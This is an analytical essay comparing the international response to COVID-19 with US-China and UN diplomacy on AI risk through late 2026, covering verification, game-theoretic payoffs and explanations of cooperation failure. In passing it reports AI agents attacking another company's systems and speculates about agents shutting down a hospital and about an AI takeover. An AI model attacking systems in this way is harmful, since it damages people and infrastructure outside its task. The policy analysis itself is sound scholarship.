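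How well states can check each other's promises on AI depends largely on what they promise. They could monitor an agreement not to publish the weights of certain models fairly well, because publication is public. They could also check limits on very large data centres with satellites, chip records and a modest number of site visits. They would need access to the developers' work to check promises to test models properly or to avoid a particular training method. A promise not to use AI for a given military purpose would be the hardest to check, because a state could break it by giving an approved model new instructions.

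The payoffs also affect how reliable the checks must be. In a stag hunt as forgiving as Katzke and Futerman's, even poor verification might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, checks must catch violations early enough for the other state to respond before the violator gets ahead.

States have the best chance of checking compliance with limits on large data centres, since a state would usually have to build a forbidden site before using it, and others might notice the construction. But as better algorithms reduce the need for large data centres, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, which are easier to hide and more likely to belong to businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

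## Which explanations of the COVID-19 failure carry over to AI?

Poor information was only one reason states cooperated badly against COVID-19. Scholars have also pointed to rivalry between great powers, the US government's unwillingness to lead, free riding, weak international organisations, nationalist leaders, blame shifting, short-sightedness and distrust of experts. Each explanation carries over to AI only if the condition it depends on also holds there.

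Johnson's *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* compares how governments acted in the first months of 2020 with the advice of Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General. Annan had urged governments to deal with "problems without passports" by working through international organisations, thinking about the long term and listening to experts. Many governments instead blamed the WHO, put narrow or short-term interests first, and disagreed about whether to follow experts' advice. Johnson considers this ordinary behaviour and expects it again in the next global crisis, unless a determined leader overcomes it.

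Basrur and Kliem (2020), in *Covid-19 and international cooperation*, found that governments' responses were mostly competitive and self-centred, but that governments also cooperated considerably. The paper asked how useful theories of international relations were for understanding this pattern. Realists expect states to look after their own security and power, so they can explain the competition more easily than the cooperation. Liberals expect states to cooperate when they share an interest, so they find the competition harder to explain. *Addressing COVID-19 during times of competitive politics and failed institutions* describes the pandemic as having all the elements liberals look for. Scientists shared their findings freely, but governments put national interests ahead of the common good.

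Scholars also disagreed about whether realism explained even the competition. Kliem (2020), in *Realism and the Coronavirus Crisis*, thought it did, and IRSEM, a French defence research institute, presented the crisis as evidence that realism was not obsolete. The political scientist Peter Henne had already objected, in Duck of Minerva's *no, Realism cannot explain the international Covid-19 response* (2020), that there is more to realism than self-interest. Realist scholars study great powers, alliances and war, and had never worked out a theory of pandemics.

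If Henne is right, realism may explain international cooperation on AI better than it explained cooperation on COVID-19, because governments expect AI to bring military power. But he also criticized realists for treating states as the only actors that matter. This is a bigger weakness in the case of AI, since private firms build most of it.

### Great-power rivalry

Rivalry hinders cooperation by making states care about relative gains. In 2020 the UN Security Council took months to pass a resolution on the pandemic. According to Johnson, China insisted that the text endorse the WHO, while the United States insisted that it not mention the WHO.

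That quarrel was mostly about prestige and blame, since neither country had much reason to fear the other's success against the virus. Rivalry between great powers also cannot explain why friendly states treated each other badly. Welsh notes that France and Germany restricted exports of drugs and medical supplies. Busby writes that the Trump administration reportedly tried to persuade German scientists to move to the United States and supply a vaccine only to Americans.

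Rivalry will probably harm cooperation on AI more than it harmed cooperation on COVID-19, because each government fears the other's success in AI. Suppressing the virus did not make China more dangerous to the United States, but having the best military AI might.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox even while they aimed nuclear weapons at each other. Eradicating smallpox did not weaken either country against the other, and both could claim credit. Some agreements on AI, such as one to share ways of keeping terrorists from using it to make a virus, would have the same advantage. A limit on the most capable systems would not, because it would affect the military balance. Rivalry is therefore a reason to expect worse cooperation on limits than there was on COVID-19, but it need not prevent cooperation on narrower dangers.

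Welsh also concludes from past cases that competition between the United States and China does not necessarily rule out cooperation on pandemics. She suggests that the two countries talk informally before or alongside any wider negotiation. This advice is easier to follow for AI than for disease, because the two countries could settle much of the AI problem between themselves.

### No state willing to lead

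Hegemonic stability theory holds that states are more likely to cooperate when one very powerful state pays for much of the effort and rewards or pressures others to join. The economist Charles Kindleberger used this idea to explain why states failed to cooperate during the Great Depression, when Britain could no longer lead and the United States did not want to. The political scientist Steve Saideman argued in *COVID-19 Breathes Life into Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Duck of Minerva, 2020) that the United States still had plenty of capacity to lead but chose not to. He thought China a poor substitute because an authoritarian government's first response to bad news is to deny it.

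The United States had led international responses to disease before. By Busby's account, it had contributed more than $90 billion to the global fight against AIDS since 2003. American law limited its share of one large international fund to a third, so the fund could receive the full American contribution only if other donors gave at least twice as much. When Ebola spread in West Africa, the Obama administration announced it would spend $1 billion. The Trump administration gave $30 million to the WHO's coronavirus appeal before suspending contributions.

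A leading state may pay for everyone when its own benefit is large enough. Suppose a health programme costs 10 and brings the leading state 15 and everyone else 60. The leading state gains 5 even if it pays the whole bill, so free riding by the others does not stop it. In 2020 the United States probably stood to gain far more than it would have spent, so its refusal was puzzling.

For AI, the leading state's refusal would be less puzzling. Suppose it gains the same 15 in safety from limits on AI, but loses 40 in income and military advantage. If it acts alone, it loses 25 overall. The others would still gain 60, so in principle they could pay it 25 or more to change its mind. In practice, they would have to compensate the world's richest country, which partly wants an advantage over them.

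This makes the lack of a leader more serious for AI than it was for the virus. Even a generous United States could not have stopped COVID-19 alone, but it has most of the world's AI computing capacity and could slow development a great deal. However, the United States also benefits most from AI development, the source of the danger it has the most power to reduce. It could still lead where doing so requires little sacrifice, for instance by paying for safety research that other countries can use.

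Johnson admits that scholars do not say enough about why leadership fades. A tired or divided country may want to lead again after an election, but one that makes money from the hazard has a reason to avoid leading even when it is neither tired nor divided.

### Free riding and unequal costs

Scholars disagree about how much free riding mattered in the pandemic. *How Will COVID-19 Impact on the Governance of Global Health*, a review of expert opinion, reports the view that a single free rider could ruin the world's chances of defeating the virus. Welsh thinks free riding was a minor problem, partly because rich countries can protect themselves. Poor countries receive outbreak warnings and pay less for them than rich countries do, but the warnings are of little use to governments that cannot afford to act on them.

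Welsh contrasts this with climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so rising emissions in one country can cancel out cuts in another. Loss of control over AI is more like climate change than a pandemic in this respect, because even a careful country could not protect itself behind a border. Her point about self-protection therefore does not hold for AI.

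However, few states could build such a system, and each of them affects the danger a great deal. In the earlier example with five states, a state that stopped alone would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 4. If two states created the same total danger of 20%, a state that stopped alone would avoid an expected loss of 10, equal to what it gave up.

With two states, the temptation to free ride is much weaker, but a slightly bigger prize restores it. If AI is worth 15 to each state instead of 10, both carry on and each ends up with 15 − 20 = −5, when each could have had 0 if both had stopped. The free-riding explanation therefore predicts roughly as much cooperation on AI as on the pandemic, because there are fewer states to persuade, but each has more to gain by refusing than most countries gained by neglecting the virus.

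Welsh puts more weight on unequal costs. When states revised the health regulations in 2005, they required every country to build its ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, but created no fund to help poor countries do so. Many countries did not comply. In trade and environmental agreements, by contrast, states have often compensated countries that bear heavier costs or given them lighter obligations.

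An agreement on AI would also disadvantage some states more than others. A freeze at current levels would keep the leader ahead, so a state in second place would want something in return. The obvious compensation would be chips or access to the best models, but these might help that state overtake the leader. Money would be safer, but a government that wants AI for its army may not accept it. Compensation that would work between friendly states can therefore fail between rivals.

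States can also come to regret a bargain. Welsh describes how a government may sign a treaty to protect foreign investors and then find it irresistible to seize a valuable investment. A state that accepts limits on AI while it is behind may be similarly tempted to break them after a breakthrough puts it ahead.

### Weak international organisations

The WHO could warn governments about the virus but could not make them act. Johnson explains that organisations like it are easy to blame whether or not governments control them closely. Member states complain that the staff are unaccountable if they have little control over them, but if they have a lot, powerful members can use that control to punish or steer the organisation, as the United States did by suspending its contributions.

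Governments had chosen to keep the WHO weak. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, it dealt forcefully and effectively with its members. Its staff then tried to write the tools they had used into the new health regulations, but Brazil, Canada, China, India, Russia and others would not give it real power over governments that broke the rules. According to Busby, member states also cut its budget after the 2008 financial crisis, especially for responding to pandemics.

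The WHO did well against SARS in 2003 with fewer formal powers than it had in 2020, so it is doubtful that its weakness was an independent cause of the later failure. Governments can let a weak organisation act boldly if they want to cooperate, or keep it weak or ignore it if they do not.

AI has no equivalent of the WHO, and no international body has the authority to investigate an AI accident or require governments to report one. If weak organisations were a major cause of the pandemic failure, this absence is a reason to expect worse cooperation on AI. But two states that negotiate directly need a central body much less than nearly 200 states do, so this explanation gives no strong reason to expect either better or worse cooperation.

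### Nationalist leaders

Busby put most of the blame on President Trump, who believed that other countries had long cheated the United States and saw cooperation as a contest with winners and losers. Brookings' *Polarization, populism, and the performance of international organizations during the coronavirus crisis* cites broader causes, including political polarisation in the United States, a longing there to "put America first", and the spread of populism in several countries at once. Populists present themselves as defenders of ordinary people against an elite, and international organisations are an easy target because they are distant and staffed by experts.

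Trump left office in January 2021, which provides a partial test of whether his leadership explains the failure. President Biden was friendlier towards the WHO, but some kinds of cooperation hardly improved. Welsh describes how, that May, the United States and Russia slowed European efforts to begin negotiating a pandemic treaty at once. In June the G7 pledged 870 million vaccine doses over the following year, but the world needed an estimated 11 billion to vaccinate 70% of its people by the end of 2022. Few European leaders shared Trump's outlook, yet their governments had also restricted exports and made their own vaccine deals.

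Trump's beliefs explain the suspension of WHO funding and the quarrel over the virus's name better than they explain who got vaccines. A milder version of Busby's argument still holds. Trump did unusual damage, but many other leaders put their own countries first when supplies were short.

This explanation applies to AI for now, because Trump is president again and has rejected a slowdown. It predicts cooperation about as poor as in 2020 while he and leaders like him remain in power. Unlike the other explanations, it could stop applying suddenly, since his term ends in January 2029. But his successor might still want to race, since the proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI came before Trump returned to office.

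Leaders with strong personal power can also make agreements that more cautious governments would not. Busby thought that Trump and President Xi might cooperate whenever both saw an advantage in it, but that either could turn hostile as soon as hostility served him better at home. An AI agreement that depended on such leaders could be reached quickly but could also fail quickly, so it would be particularly weak protection against a danger that might take years to appear.

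### Blame

Blaming foreigners can help a government escape its own voters' anger. Busby points out that Trump, who faced an election that November, turned on the WHO for being too close to Beijing two months after effusively praising China's response. President Xi also had reason to worry, because China's economy shrank by 6.8% in the first quarter of 2020. Chinese officials suggested that the American military had brought the virus to China.

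Not all of the criticism of the WHO was an excuse. More than 100 countries supported an independent investigation of its response, and many of their governments had no election to win by supporting it. Squatrito, in *Could COVID-19 herald the renewal of international cooperation?*, calls the American attacks on the WHO both scapegoating and a sign of a wider attempt to withdraw from international cooperation. If the attacks were part of that attempt, blame was partly a cause of the failure to cooperate and partly a result of it.

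In 2020 there were millions of victims, and states could argue indefinitely about who was to blame because nobody could establish where the virus came from. Advanced AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster, so governments have much less to blame each other for. If blame were the only obstacle, it should be easier to cooperate before an AI accident than it was during the pandemic.

After an accident, an AI system would usually have a known maker. This could help by settling the question of origin, which has been disputed for years in the case of the virus. A government could also punish the company responsible without admitting fault itself, though it might find a favoured company hard to disown. But victims abroad would know whom to ask for compensation, which would give both the company and its government a reason to hide what had happened.

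After an AI accident, the developer's nationality would probably matter most. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, both companies were American, so the accident caused no dispute between governments over responsibility. If a Chinese company's agents had shut down an American hospital, the American government might have suspected a deliberate attack. An accident could therefore damage cooperation more than blame did in 2020, especially if the victim's government did not believe it was an accident.

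### Short horizons

Governments often delay painful measures even when acting early would do less harm. According to Johnson, some were slow to report problems in 2020, and others delayed lockdowns because they hoped to profit from staying open while competitors closed. When measures worked, public support for further action could also fall. The virologist advising Germany's government complained that people saw hospitals coping and could not understand why the shops had to close, and that many Germans blamed him for crippling the economy.

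He called this the prevention paradox, meaning that a precaution looks less necessary the better it works. In the pandemic, Germans who doubted the lockdown could at least see what was happening in New York or Spain, which had acted later. If AI developers prevent a takeover, people will have no similar comparison to show what would have happened without the precautions.

The delay between paying for a precaution and benefiting from it may also be much longer for AI than it was for COVID-19. In March 2020, a government that did nothing could expect full hospitals within weeks. Suppose instead that a precaution costs $10 billion now and prevents a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. Over ten years the chance of the disaster is about 18%, so the expected loss is about $18 billion and the precaution is worth taking. Over four years the chance is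 about 8% and the expected loss about $8 billion, so a leader who considers only a four-year term would refuse.

Even if the danger from AI will arrive within the current leaders' terms, as someone who thinks it is near might argue, that would motivate those leaders to act only if they believed it. Meanwhile, AI is already producing profits.

Johnson adds that cooperation breaks down when states stop expecting to deal with each other again. Governments knew they would go on trading and negotiating after the pandemic, but a government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate permanently can't count on that. This explanation therefore predicts clearly worse cooperation on AI than on COVID-19.

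### Distrust of experts

Health advisers in many countries recommended similar measures in 2020, with Sweden a notable exception. The governments of New Zealand and South Korea readily followed the advice, while those of Brazil and Russia resisted it. Experts also sometimes disagreed in public. In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries published a letter contradicting the WHO's statements on how the virus spread through the air.

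A WHO official told Johnson that people expect health experts to summarise the evidence, change their recommendations as they learn more, and advise on the consequences of different policies. Changing a recommendation is good science, but it can make the public think that the experts do not know what they are doing. Advising on policy is even harder. Epidemiologists are unelected, and although they know how closing schools affects infections, they may not know how it affects children's education or their parents' work.

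Specialists in AI face the same difficulties, and they also disagree about the danger itself. Politicians who ignored epidemiologists had to reject the advice of most of a profession, but they can ignore warnings about AI without doing so. Many of the best-informed specialists also work for companies that would gain or lose from the policies they recommend.

Distrust of experts is a separate problem from disagreement among them, however. If AI researchers reached a consensus, sceptical politicians might still dismiss it, as some did in the pandemic. But governments that listen to experts would have one less excuse. Until there is a consensus, this explanation predicts worse cooperation on AI than there was against the virus.

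### What the explanations predict

| Explanation | Condition it needs | Does it hold for AI? | Cooperation compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry | States fear a rival's gains | Yes, more strongly | Worse on limits; possible on narrower dangers |
| No leading state | The strongest state will not bear the cost | Yes, and it profits from the hazard | Worse |
| Free riding | A state gains by leaving the effort to others | Yes, but few states matter | Similar |
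| Unequal costs | Some states lose more, and nobody compensates them | Yes, and compensation may help a rival | Worse |
| Weak organisations | States need a central body that they have kept weak | Partly: none exists, but two states can do without one | Similar |
| Nationalist leaders | Such leaders are in power | Yes, for now | Similar until they leave |
| Blame shifting | There is a victim and someone to blame | Not until a serious accident | Better before an accident, probably worse after |
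| Short horizons | The costs come before the benefits | Yes, more strongly | Worse |
| Distrust of experts | Leaders can dismiss expert advice | Yes, and the experts disagree more | Worse |

Many of these rows describe the same events, so five predictions of worse cooperation are not five independent reasons to expect it. Trump's suspension of WHO funding, for example, could be evidence of rivalry with China, a missing leader, a weak organisation, a nationalist president or blame shifting. The explanations also affect each other, because a nationalist president is less likely to lead, and a country that will not lead weakens international organisations.

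The forecast also depends on which explanation one accepts, even when the facts about the pandemic are the same. Suppose someone thinks the next American president has a 50% chance of reaching an effective AI agreement with China if Busby was right about the importance of leaders, but only a 10% chance if rivalry was the main cause of the failure in 2020. If she considers the two explanations equally likely, her forecast is 30%. If she is 80% confident in Busby's, it is 42%, and if she is 20% confident, it is 18%.

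The explanations also lead to different remedies. People who blame weak organisations will want to build a strong one for AI, but those who blame rivalry will expect the rivals to keep that organisation powerless. They will look first for an agreement that leaves the balance of power between the rivals unchanged.

### Why one pandemic cannot rank the causes

In 2020 nearly all the suspected causes of the failure were present at once. The great powers were hostile to each other, the American president disliked cooperation, the WHO was weak and supplies were short. The failure alone therefore does not show which cause mattered most. Busby accepts that no single level of explanation is complete, whether it is individual leaders, types of government or the international system.

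Changes during the pandemic help a little in identifying what caused the failure. The change of president in 2021 suggests that Trump did not cause most of the competition over vaccines. Comparisons with other crises can help more, especially crises where some of the possible causes were missing. For example, the United States and China worked together on both the 2008 financial crisis and the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014.

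| Crisis | Great-power rivalry | Nationalist US president? | Were rich states short of supplies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Severe | No | No | Eradication, by a narrow margin |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Milder | No | No | Fairly good coordination |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | Milder | No | Yes, of vaccine | Poor countries had limited access to vaccine |
| Ebola, 2014 | Milder | No | No | A late response, then large contributions |
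| COVID-19, 2020 | Severe | Yes | Yes | Poor coordination |
| COVID-19, 2021 | Severe | No | Yes, at first | More aid, but very unequal access to vaccine |

Ebola suggests that countries can cooperate despite a weak WHO when a powerful state is willing to act. Welsh counts the WHO's handling of that epidemic among its notable failures, yet the United States sent money, experts and troops. But Ebola was an easier case because it spread less readily than COVID-19 and began in countries that mattered little to the world economy, so rich countries did not need the same supplies for themselves.

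Barack Obama was president during both the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and the WHO had similar powers in each. In 2009 rich countries wanted the flu vaccine for their own people, and poor countries did not get enough. In 2014 rich countries had few cases of Ebola, and there was no approved vaccine to compete for. Scarcity at home therefore seems to explain vaccine inequality better than the character of the president does. This is worrying for AI, because first place in a race will always be scarce.

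The effects of rivalry and leadership are hard to separate in these crises. Between 2014 and 2020, relations between the United States and China became much worse, and Americans elected a president who was hostile to cooperation. Either change could explain why the two countries did better against Ebola than against COVID-19. The superpowers cooperated against smallpox despite severe rivalry, which is some evidence that rivalry alone doesn't prevent cooperation, but that campaign was cheap and did not affect the military balance.

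The financial crisis may be the closest of these cases to AI. Private firms created the hazard, and governments wanted to keep those firms because they brought in jobs and taxes. The crisis also had a known source, American mortgage lending, but China and other countries still worked with the United States through the G20. Countries may therefore still be able to cooperate after an AI accident, even if they know who built the system.

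The contrast between 2008 and 2020 is also somewhat smaller than it looks. Busby thought the G20's $5 trillion promise of March 2020 mostly affirmed what countries were already doing at home. Governments coordinate their spending fairly easily when each wants to spend anyway. They found it harder to share masks, and limits on AI would require them to give up something they want.

Banks also differ from AI developers in ways that made cooperation easier. No government expected a foreign bank to give a rival country a decisive military advantage, and governments could rescue failed banks with public money. Most importantly, the major powers agreed on stricter banking rules only after the crash had exposed the weaknesses of the old ones, whereas they would have to agree on AI rules before a disaster because the harm may be irreversible.

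## Has AI diplomacy gone as the comparison predicts?

Most explanations of the COVID-19 failure predict that states will cooperate worse on limiting AI than they did against the virus, though perhaps not on narrower dangers such as terrorism. By late November 2026 there had been enough diplomacy on both problems for a first test of this prediction. Five measures can be used to compare them: how long states took to issue a joint statement after the alarm, how much information they share, what they have bound themselves to do, how much money they have provided, and whether the two strongest states, the United States and China, took part.

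### Health since 2020

The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and the leaders of the G20, including Trump and Xi, issued a joint statement 56 days later. The UN Security Council, where the United States and China quarrelled over whether to mention the WHO, did not call for a pause in armed conflicts until 1 July, 153 days after the declaration. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people.

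A treaty took much longer. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind, but it doesn't bind anyone yet. It needs 60 ratifications, and countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

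The annex is meant to settle a bargain. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Without such a bargain, poor countries may help to create vaccines they cannot get. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO in 2007 for this reason.

Countries are still quarrelling over vaccines as they did in 2021, but the dispute is now about contracts. It is hard to tie the sharing of pathogen data to the sharing of vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want to let users see the genetic sequences anonymously. A company could then develop a vaccine from a sequence without anyone knowing that it owed something in return, and poorer countries would have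 to share their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccine.

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the talks were calm and that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November that the new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027. Even if negotiators meet it, they will finish more than seven years after the emergency began.

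The United States will probably not join the Pandemic Agreement. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025 and pulled out of the negotiations on the agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later, so the WHO lost a major donor but kept China as a member.

### AI from Bletchley to the United Nations

AI has no equivalent of the WHO's declaration, so any starting date for the alarm is partly a matter of choice. One candidate is 30 May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park 155 days later. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

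That is almost exactly as long as the Security Council took in 2020, but the match means little because it depends on which dates are chosen. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 more than doubles the delay for AI, and counting to the G20 statement cuts the delay for the virus by almost two-thirds. The two statements also required little of the states that made them. Neither problem looks clearly worse by this measure.

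The summits soon focused less on safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. For the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers replaced "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Action". Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many attendees saw the Paris summit more as a trade show for promoting AI than as a forum for managing it. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. They also renamed their AI safety institutes. India held the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

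The United Nations has tried to include the many countries that had no part in earlier efforts. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every government can take part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) presents the two bodies as progress towards a system centred on the UN. The panel could help countries reach a shared assessment of the risk, which they lack, but neither body can make binding rules.

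Money has been scarce too. Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that when UN members met at the Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less ..." for an ambitious new institution. The WHO's coronavirus appeals fell short, but the WHO could at least ask for money and spend it. AI has no comparable common fund. The shortage of money may matter less for AI than it did for the virus, because the countries that most need to act on AI can afford to pay for themselves.

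### Chips and nuclear weapons

Before 2026, the United States and China had agreed on one specific rule about AI. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi said that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had much to lose by agreeing, since leaders would not want to give a machine a power they guard so closely. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports little further cooperation until the spring of 2026.

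The main dealings between the United States and China over AI were about chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. On 16 November 2026 it announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from renting computers with the best American chips in other countries. The next day China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

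Unlike the mask shortage of 2020, this dispute would not end if factories increased production, because the United States has chips to sell but does not want China to have the best ones. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and that he would not mind if it got none.

The controls may also be failing to achieve their aims. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave less room for cooperation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, partly confirmed the first point. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he noted a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build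 its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the controls still give the United States time, though they also give China a reason to rely less on American chips.

### The talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first one had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first held as part of the trade talks, though officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and then let the meetings lapse.

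When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

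The announcement left out most of what such a channel needs to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that the channel had no starting date and that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. The International Health Regulations settle such questions for disease, yet China was still slow to cooperate in January 2020. An AI channel with no rules is unlikely to do better when a government has something to hide.

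The two sides did discuss AI before the deadline. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent had said beforehand that they would advance the dialogue there. He gave the dialogue four aims: to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct line for serious incidents. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

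The meeting produced something specific on only one of the four aims. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI" is "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) The incident channel had made no visible progress. The Straits Times said in November that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" it, which is less than the White House had announced in September.

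Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change of tone, because he had until then insisted that regulation would help China to win. But he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

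Other results from that trip were also vague. Trump's meeting with Xi and President Putin of Russia produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, and the trade deal he signed with Thailand was unfinished. The lack of detail on AI is therefore weak evidence that AI itself is the obstacle.

Trade with China makes a better comparison, because the same two leaders agreed in May to set up both a Board of Trade and an AI dialogue. The board first met on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The trade agreement had therefore led to a working group and meetings with an agenda within about six months. The consultant George Chen told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively easy to advance and might build trust for harder subjects. Buyers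 and sellers of farm exports also want a deal, whereas few in the AI industry would support a limit they had to obey.

### Does AI lag behind health?

By some measures, the United States and China have made less progress on AI than on disease, as we would expect if AI were simply the harder problem. By other measures, they have made more progress on AI.

| Yardstick | Disease | AI |
|---|---|---|
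| From alarm to joint statement | 56 days (G20) or 153 days (Security Council) | 155 days, counting from May 2023 |
| Sharing information | A legal duty to report within 24 hours | An incident channel without published rules |
| Binding commitments | Health regulations in force; Pandemic Agreement waiting for its annex | No treaty that binds both the United States and China |
| Money | Common appeals that donors only partly met | No comparable common fund |
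| The two strongest states | China takes part; the United States has left the WHO | Both take part in direct talks |

AI is far behind disease in international law and institutions, partly because states began cooperating on disease much earlier. They founded the WHO in 1948 and have had binding health rules for longer than most AI companies have existed. The gap therefore doesn't show that states would have found it easier to agree on disease if they had started on both at the same time.

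The last yardstick gives the opposite result. Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI do not lag behind those on health, and at the level of heads of state they seem to be ahead. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings, while the United States was leaving the World Health Organization and had rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations. The headline results of the three meetings did not include pandemics. They did include cooperation against fentanyl, but that is more a matter of policing and customs than of disease.

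That counts against the simplest version of the pandemic warning, that states which couldn't cooperate against a virus won't even try with AI. It fits better with the explanations in the previous section, which predicted trouble mainly over limits. Bessent and Trump have talked about terrorists, incidents and human control of weapons, all concerns on both countries' lists of risks. Neither government has offered to build less capable AI. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their lead.

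The Chinese economist Cui Fan described the American aim well in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. China would have little reason to accept that arrangement for long, except where the shared danger was large enough to outweigh the disadvantage of being second.

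The talks also show that the previous section was too simple in forecasting cooperation about as poor as in 2020 while nationalist leaders remain in power. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, and has taken the US out of the WHO, but he was willing to promise guardrails with Xi. He seems to object more to organisations with many members than to cooperation itself. That objection does much more harm to pandemic control, which needs nearly every country, than to an AI agreement, which could begin with two.

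### Why are they talking?

A sceptic would answer that a promise to cooperate doesn't show what a state intends. In the stag hunt table at the start, a state that plans to defect gets 3 if the other state cooperates and only 2 if the other defects too. It therefore has a reason to promise cooperation, so that the other will cooperate. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. Promises can still help two states that both want to cooperate, but they can't show either state that the other wants to.

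The announcements so far should therefore change an observer's mind only slightly. Suppose she starts out thinking the two governments are equally likely to be serious or to want only good publicity. If serious governments would announce joint guardrails 90% of the time and unserious ones 70%, the announcement raises her confidence that they are serious from 50% to about 56%. Her confidence would rise from 50% to about 91% if one government instead used the channel to admit an embarrassing accident, assuming a serious government would do so half the time and an unserious one only 5%. Neither government is publicly known to have made such an admission.

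The new chip restrictions, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, are less damaging to the talks than they appear, because a government that wanted to cooperate on accidents might still want to stay ahead, as the superpowers did during the Cold War. But China may take the restrictions as evidence that the United States is worried about Chinese AI rather than AI in general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who says the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the friction it has caused.

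AI diplomacy may also look good because nothing has tested it. The worst behaviour of 2020 came after the virus had spread, when masks were scarce and leaders needed someone to blame. It may therefore be fairer to compare AI in 2026 with health in 2019. By then, states had binding rules on disease and an organisation with decades of experience, and the United States and China had worked together against Ebola a few years earlier. This was much more than states have for AI, and cooperation still broke down within weeks.

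The incident channel would face the same problem. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A line existed, but it was no use when China did not want to talk. An AI accident that looked like an attack would put both governments under more pressure than the balloon did.

A more hopeful explanation is that AI frightens the strongest states in particular. Before the May summit, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because hackers could have exploited it, and TAG24 reports that this drew attention to the threat to computer networks. By mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that worries about cybersecurity were changing attitudes. When Trump announced the guardrails, he was facing a growing number of technical failures in the United States, which had led him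 to replace the White House's cyber director. These threats fall heavily on rich countries because their hospitals, banks and armed forces depend most on computers.

Danger alone does not explain cooperation between the United States and China, since COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans without bringing the two governments together. AI may differ because each country depends partly on the other to reduce the danger. The United States could protect its people from the virus with its own vaccines, but it cannot secure its networks against a Chinese model by regulating American companies.

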